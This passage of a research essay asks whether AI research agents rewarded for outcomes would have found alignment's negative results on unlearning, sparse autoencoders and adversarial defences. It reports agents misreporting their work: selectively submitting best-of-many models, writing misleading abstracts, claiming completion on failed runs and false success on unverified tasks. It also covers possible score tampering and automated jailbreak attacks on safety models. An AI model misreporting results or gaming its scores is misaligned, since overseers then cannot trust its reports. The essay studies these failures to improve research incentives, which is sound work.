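Selective reporting is harder to excuse as carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the selection that its rules did not allow.

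*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five drafts written by research agents, each re-run by a reviewer. The reported numbers were all reproducible, but the abstracts were misleading. One led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another project, a planned control using scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did, and the agent ignored a rule it had written in advance for that case.

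After the review, the agents added the missing conditions, and the second paper now states that it had not established the effect. The null results were already in the files, and the agents reported them properly once a reviewer pointed them out. The reviewer did not check the final versions.

Some agents don't acknowledge failure. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a study of ten models in one piece of agent software found that 641 of 849 failed runs, about 75%, ended with a message that the work was complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a smaller case in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed none of them. The agent's claims matched its results only after the developer built in checks that it had to pass.

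### Agents that succeed by breaking things

An agent scored on breaking a defence succeeds by producing a negative result about that defence. Nasr and colleagues and OpenAI each used reinforcement learning to train attackers that succeeded in this way.

People still did much of the research around these agents. Nasr and colleagues, for example, chose the defences and drew the general conclusion. An agent's failure to break a defence is also poor evidence that the defence is sound, since human participants succeeded in the cases where the automated search failed.

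### Score as instruction, score as training

OpenAI's attacker received outcome rewards in the strict sense. The agent in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* received a predicted gain, which is close to an outcome reward. Neither Anthropic study describes training the research agents on their scores, and Kirgis and colleagues likewise relied on instructions and reviews. Shi and colleagues analysed runs by general-purpose models on benchmark tasks. All of these models had presumably gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks with checkable answers, so some of their score-chasing may come from that earlier training.

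Nobody has yet shown how to reward an agent for handling failure well. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might serve as a training signal, since the automated reviewer never accepted the agents' poor drafts. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer may simply reject everything. Shi and colleagues measure how agents treat contradicted ideas, but their method takes a median of 652 language model calls per run, which they consider too many for a training reward. They also haven't tested it on agents trained to score well on it.

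Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They add that a more reward-seeking agent could cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring. Wen and colleagues expect that optimising only for outcomes would eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and propose training agents to keep their work understandable.

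## Would agents rewarded for outcomes have produced these results?

This question is counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the past decade of research with agents in place of people. The answer depends mostly on the score used as the reward. It also depends on the part of the work, because each of the three negative results took six steps, and a reward that gets an agent through one step may not help with the next.

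| Step | Unlearning | Sparse autoencoders | Adversarial defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting the claim | RMU's own developers suspected that it hid knowledge, and several other groups followed up | A team that had spent a year on SAEs asked whether they were useful | Specialists in attacks had seen earlier defences fail |
| Choosing a test | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Detecting harmful intent, with linear probes as the baseline | Attacks designed for each defence |
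| Running it | Short training runs on a public model | Training and comparing probes | Writing attack code |
| Explaining it | Noise covers knowledge that is still there | SAEs lose relevant information, for reasons still in dispute | Hidden gradients and weak tests |
| Publishing it | Research papers | A blog post, alongside other groups' papers | Papers that break many defences at once |
| Moving effort | Towards filtering training data | Towards simpler tools | Towards adaptive tests and layers of safeguards |

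The argument about SAEs and adversarial defences draws on researchers' observations of agents pursuing closely related scores. The claims below about unlearning agents are inferred from published scores.

### Unlearning

Suppose an agent's reward is a model's MMLU score minus its WMDP-Bio score, so that the agent gains by preserving general knowledge and lowering dangerous knowledge. The figures from Łucki and colleagues show which treatment this reward would favour, and how the ranking changes if the reward uses the highest WMDP-Bio score that any of five recovery methods restored:

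| Treatment | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | Reward | WMDP-Bio after the best recovery method | Reward after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.1 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 64.7 | −7.6 |
| NPO | 52.1 | 29.5 | 22.6 | 47.4 | 4.7 |
| DPO (safety training) | 49.7 | 27.9 | 21.8 | 57.3 | −7.6 |

RMU wins comfortably on the simple reward. An agent trained this way would have kept RMU until something scored higher, and it would have gained nothing by attacking it, since a successful attack doesn't change the score. The agent might even have moved further from removing knowledge. Łucki and colleagues excluded the method Embedding-Corrupted Prompts from their tests because it only filters what reaches the model and leaves the weights untouched, but they note that it outperforms the other methods. An agent with this reward would have preferred that method.

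Under the stricter reward, NPO scores highest and RMU scores the same as ordinary safety training, so an agent given that reward could have searched for unlearning that lasts. But whoever wrote the reward would already have suspected that a model can score low on WMDP and still have the knowledge it tests, so the doubt would have come from a person, not the agent.

An agent rewarded for restoring accuracy would probably have found RMU's weakness quickly, since fine-tuning is a standard tool. But the easiest way to raise accuracy is to train the model on the benchmark's questions and answers, which doesn't show what knowledge the model had kept after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues ruled this out in advance by counting unlearning as a failure only if someone could recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data with little or no relation to the missing knowledge.

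Even with that rule, an agent rewarded only for accuracy would miss part of the finding. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples restored all the accuracy lost to RMU, and ten examples restored most of it. The agent would choose the 1,000, although the result with ten is better evidence that the knowledge was still there. The reward would therefore have to fall as the amount of training data rises.

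A better reward would subtract what the attack teaches:

reward = (unlearned model's accuracy after the attack) − (accuracy after the same attack of a model that never had the knowledge)

Training on the answers raises both terms, so the agent gains little from it. Deeb and Roger could measure the second term for invented birthdays. Measuring it for real biology requires a model that never read about the subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could now serve as that model if someone applied unlearning to their unfiltered counterparts. With this reward, an agent could have run the whole experiment, though the people who designed the reward would have done most of the thinking.

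Łucki and colleagues list three other groups that tested the robustness of unlearning at about the same time, so raising the question didn't depend on one unusual person. It also had clear precedents. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmless text could undo safety training, and in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg had shown that methods for removing bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a program, were not robust. Agents can read these papers as easily as people can, but an agent rewarded for a low WMDP score has no reason to act on them.

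An agent rewarded for restoring the model's accuracy would have had some use for understanding how RMU works. Łucki and colleagues relied on that understanding to make the GCG search work, optimising a string that stops the model from recognising hazardous text. The reward would have indirectly encouraged this kind of insight, but it would not have encouraged the agent to write the insight down or to conclude that unlearning and safety training have similar weaknesses.

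### Sparse autoencoders

An agent rewarded in 2024 for accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity would have had plenty to do, because new designs kept improving on that measure. A more recent experiment gives some idea of how such an agent would have worked. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a developer of SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of synthetic activations whose true concepts are known, told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve an SAE's scores and left it running overnight.

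The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning. Within another day, with occasional hints, it reached 0.97 and matched that of the linear probes, which the developer had not thought possible. The agent's most original idea came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. The SAE makes a first estimate of which latents are active, computes the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct, and uses this to correct the estimate.

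A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE rebuilt the activations more accurately, but its latents matched the true concepts less closely. An agent rewarded for reconstruction would therefore have chosen the worse SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same problem in an existing design called Matching Pursuit, which improves reconstruction by fitting the noise that overlapping concepts create.

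This agent avoided the trap only because its score used the true concepts, which nobody knows for a real language model. The developer could not confirm that the gains carry over to language models, where the correction seemed to break SAEs at the strength that worked on the benchmark. Training an SAE on the synthetic benchmark takes about 20 minutes on one processor, but a proper test of one change on language models can cost more than $1,000. The instructions also assumed that SAEs were worth improving, and the agent had no reason to question this.

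Suppose the reward is accuracy at detecting harmful requests. An agent would try several classifiers, keep the one that did best on validation data, and end up with a linear probe or something close to it. It would have no reason to mention SAEs. Even people with this goal leave them out, as Kramár and colleagues did when they designed the probes for Gemini. If the agent had tried an SAE probe, the negative result would be one discarded option among many in its logs.

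Smith and colleagues produced a finding because they chose their task differently. They wanted one that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. The SAEs' loss to a linear probe was therefore more informative than a failure on a task that never suited them. The team also kept working on the SAEs after the first disappointing results, which a reward for detection accuracy would not have encouraged once the linear probe was ahead.

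It is hard to design a reward for the comparison itself. An agent rewarded for the margin by which an SAE beats a probe can gain by training the probe badly, and one rewarded for the opposite margin can gain by neglecting the SAE. One remedy is to give each method to a separate agent, let both tune with the same budget, and compare the results on prompts neither has seen. This might have reproduced the DeepMind result, but someone would first have had to decide that the comparison was worth making.

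The finding then led to a decision, which no score evaluates. Smith and colleagues also relied on other groups' results and on their own judgement that the field had invested too much in SAEs. An agent could write such a recommendation, but it might take years to find out whether the recommendation was right, which is too slow for a training signal.

Scores still played a large part in the decision. Google DeepMind's team thinks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without measurable tasks. Researchers gave up on reconstruction scores because they had a more useful score to compare them with, and an agent could have calculated that score just as well.

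### Adversarial defences

Of the three cases, adversarial defences suit outcome rewards best. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that a program can check an attack by measuring the defended model's accuracy on the altered images. Researchers in the field care about that accuracy itself, so the score is not a proxy.

People and models have already divided the work in several ways. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) attacked a defence that a leading security conference had just published. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions, and the attack showed that the defence was no more robust than an undefended model. Carlini himself had noticed warning signs in the original evaluation and made most of the choices about how to attack the defence.

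*AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could break defences without human help. Agents received a paper and its code and had to produce altered images that fooled the defended classifier. The benchmark had 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on the subject. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the published defences, where the best agent reached 21%.

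Those figures date from March 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents working in a loop without human help had developed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the agents' attacks succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests that the agents had not used in development, compared with at most 50% for earlier methods. The researchers propose making this kind of automated search the minimum test for any new defence.

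This suggests that agents rewarded for breaking defences could have produced most of the individual breaks described by Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues, but they would first have needed several things from people.

Agents would have needed working code for the defences they attacked. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. After several hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46 papers, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They warn that a successful attack on their version of a defence doesn't prove that the defence itself is broken, because they may have chosen poor settings.

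The agents would also have needed a claim specific enough for an attack to disprove. In 2020 Carlini complained that InstaHide, a privacy method, claimed to be private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it. Unlearning had a similar gap, because without a strict definition of removal, a developer can respond to any recovery of the supposedly removed information by saying the method never promised to prevent it. Deeb and Roger wrote such a definition before they tested for removal.

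An agent rewarded for each broken defence would be most likely to miss the wider lesson. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, and that published attack papers instead identify a failure shared by eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences. Athalye and colleagues explained the failures of seven defences with one idea, hidden gradients, but an agent would get the same reward for breaking them with seven unrelated tricks.

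Rewarding agents for attacks that work on defences they have not seen would favour attacks on weaknesses that defences share. The *Claudini* agents developed some attacks on unrelated models, and these also worked against a model trained to resist prompt injection. An attack that transfers doesn't explain why the defences fail, but it gives researchers a strong hint about where to look for an explanation.

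The result reverses if agents are rewarded for robustness against a fixed test. Researchers hid gradients unintentionally, and an agent that runs hundreds of experiments would find such shortcuts sooner. An agent rewarded on the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise would therefore have repeated the field's errors. Training an attacker and a defender against each other would help, although this did not fully protect the Go programs.

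### Researchers chase scores too

One objection is that this argument compares agents with an idealised scientist. Human researchers also pursue benchmarks, and their careers depend on papers that report improvements. If people produced the three negative results under that pressure, perhaps agents would too.

Some of the best measurements of the pressure to report positive results come from outside alignment. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations governing fluids, a task for which engineers already have fast standard programs. Of the 82 articles that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and four that it did worse.

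They then examined how the 76 articles had made the comparison. Standard programs can trade accuracy for speed, so a fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Ignoring this trade-off can lead to the absurd conclusion that a program is many times faster than itself. A fair test also uses an efficient standard program. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

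McGreivy and Hakim also measured how often articles leave out unfavorable speed comparisons. They examined 60 articles on a machine-learning method widely known to be slower than standard programs for these problems. Only 8% mentioned the comparison in the abstract and 12% mentioned it anywhere, whereas 80% of the 76 articles that reported a win for machine learning put it in the abstract. In a wider sample of 232 abstracts that described experimental results, none reported only negative ones.

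McGreivy and Hakim say this is evidence of selective reporting, not proof, and the problem may be worse in fluid simulation than in other fields. But a weak baseline probably explains much of the apparent advantage of Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers too. Researchers trying to publish papers seem to behave much as we would expect agents rewarded for beating a baseline to behave.

Some negative results are also easier to publish than others. Leading conferences regularly publish attack papers, and other researchers have shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. A finding that a method merely adds nothing is harder to publish. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in machine learning has seen little activity in recent years, although one large conference hosts a workshop for them. Smith and colleagues released their SAE findings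 as a collection of "snippets" that they hadn't considered a good fit for a paper.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects similar stories. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a popular one only because the new method's developers had tuned the popular one badly. He said publicly that the community would not value a paper about this, and he never documented it outside Twitter. A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. These are anecdotes, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and there are counterexamples. A 2021 critique of reinforcement learning research won an award, though only after the field had lost years to supposed improvements that weren't real.

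The objection is right that people and agents face similar temptations, but they probably differ in how many incentives operate at once. RMU's developers gained if the method worked, and the groups that attacked it gained if it didn't. Smith and colleagues could publish a disappointing result on a forum and keep their jobs. If a laboratory trains all its agents on one score, no rival group gains from the opposite result.

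A laboratory could supply variety by training different agents on different rewards, and researchers could test whether that would be enough. They could take questions whose answers are known but unpublished, some of them null results, and give them to human teams, agents that share one reward, and agents with opposed rewards. If the agents that share one reward reported the null results as often as the human teams did, the argument in this section would be much weaker.

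### Paying for refutations

If the reward is the problem, a developer could change it to favour refutation. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a similar change for human researchers, a conference track for papers that correct earlier ones. Reviewers would judge a submission by its rigour, its tone, whether it addresses a central claim, and the influence of the work it criticises. The developers of the criticised method would take part in the review.

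Rewarding agents for refutations works well when the proof is easy to check. An altered image that fools a classifier proves that the classifier can be fooled, however clumsily the agent found it. A claim that a method doesn't work has no such proof, because a bug or a small sample can produce the same result. In the SAE experiment, one of the agent's programs had a bug that kept it from testing anything, and the agent confidently declared that the idea had failed. It corrected the claim only when the developer told it to check the code.

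The share of false refutations could be high. Suppose agents examine 100 published claims, of which 30 are wrong. They correctly refute 27 of the 30, but they also mistakenly refute a fifth of the 70 sound claims, which is 14. About a third of the 41 refutations they are rewarded for are therefore false. If a second group of agents with the same error rates must confirm each refutation, about 24 true and 3 false ones remain, so the false share falls to roughly 10%. This assumes the two groups make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

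People make such mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation of a defence against adversarial images whose own experiments contained errors, and its developers had to revise their claims. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by sending their attacks to the defences' developers before publication. The same check would help with agents, but it takes developers' time, and thousands of automated refutations would soon exhaust their patience.

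Another proposal is to reward an agent for matching a new method with a simpler one, the kind of result that undermined SAEs. If the agent has to beat the score that the method's developers published, it doesn't need to rerun the method and so can't sabotage it. This reward would have given an agent with access to Anthropic's bioweapons prompts a good reason to try better probes on them. It would not have led to DeepMind's test on harmful intent, because no one had yet published an SAE score to beat.

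An agent rewarded for beating published results with simple methods might find many targets. McGreivy and Hakim reproduced ten results with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method outperformed the new one. One published speed-up of about 1,000 times shrank to seven times, and another method reported as 24 times faster was actually ten times slower. The two researchers chose mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. The reward would also have to be based on fresh test data, since an agent that tries hundreds of simple methods will beat some published scores by luck.

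A developer could test this proposal now by giving agents a random sample of recent alignment papers and rewarding them for simpler methods that match the published scores. Engineers who don't know which method won would then repeat each comparison on new data. The proposal works if most of the agents' simpler methods still match the published ones.

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's question and design before anyone runs it, and the journal promises to publish the outcome whatever it is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing the format for claims they already doubted, but its size suggests that guaranteeing publication brings out many results that would otherwise go unpublished.

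For agents, the equivalent of a registered report is to reward a sound plan and faithful reporting, whatever the result. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this by freezing each agent's written rationale before the experiment. But a reward for the plan is no longer an outcome reward, because someone has to judge whether the question is interesting and the design fair. If a model is the judge, agents may learn to write plans that merely score well. Registered reports therefore support a case for rewarding research in other ways, and they don't show that outcome rewards would have worked.

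Lee also warns against rewarding failure indiscriminately. He distinguishes studies that fail because the method was flawed, sound experiments that find no effect, and studies where nobody can tell which of the two happened. He says many low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reporting. Many of the abandoned ideas in agents' logs are probably of the third kind, since the agents often tested them on small samples or with faulty code. Before rewarding null results, a developer would have to show that reviewers can sort them reliably, for example by mixing experiments whose true result is already known into a collection of agents' failures.

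### Cheap checks

A last reply is that agents don't need good incentives if they are cheap enough. At the $22 an hour Anthropic paid for its agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, someone could check every important claim in a field several times. Lee adds that language models can search records of failure that no person has time to read, which removes an old excuse for not publishing them.

Agents seem likely to help with running tests and writing them up. The badly tuned training method went undocumented because a paper wasn't worth the researcher's effort, and an agent could have written that paper in an afternoon. An agent could also repair the outdated software that kept most of the published defences out of *AutoAdvExBench*.

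Lower costs help less with the other steps, because someone must still ask for the check and believe the answer. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from producing ideas to evaluating them, and it says it chose its problem because the problem had a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. Neither the harmful-intent experiment nor the fine-tuning of RMU was expensive, so cheaper computing probably would not have brought them forward by much.

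Agents may also be slow to doubt a published claim. Lee suspects that models trained mostly on papers about successes overestimate how often experiments succeed. He has not tested this, but proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials and comparing their predictions with the results. The same test would work for alignment techniques, using follow-up studies published after the models' training ended.

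If models turn out to be well calibrated, the case for quick checks becomes much stronger, but researchers would still need to know whether an agent reports a doubt when its reward doesn't depend on doing so. They could test this by planting a flawed technique in a project, along with a benchmark score that makes it look sound. One set of agents would be rewarded for raising the score and another for correctly judging whether the technique works, with the same budget for each. If the argument here is right, the agents rewarded for the score will build on the flawed technique and seldom mention the flaw, even when their own logs contain the evidence. If they report it as often as the others do, the choice of reward matters less than the three cases suggest.
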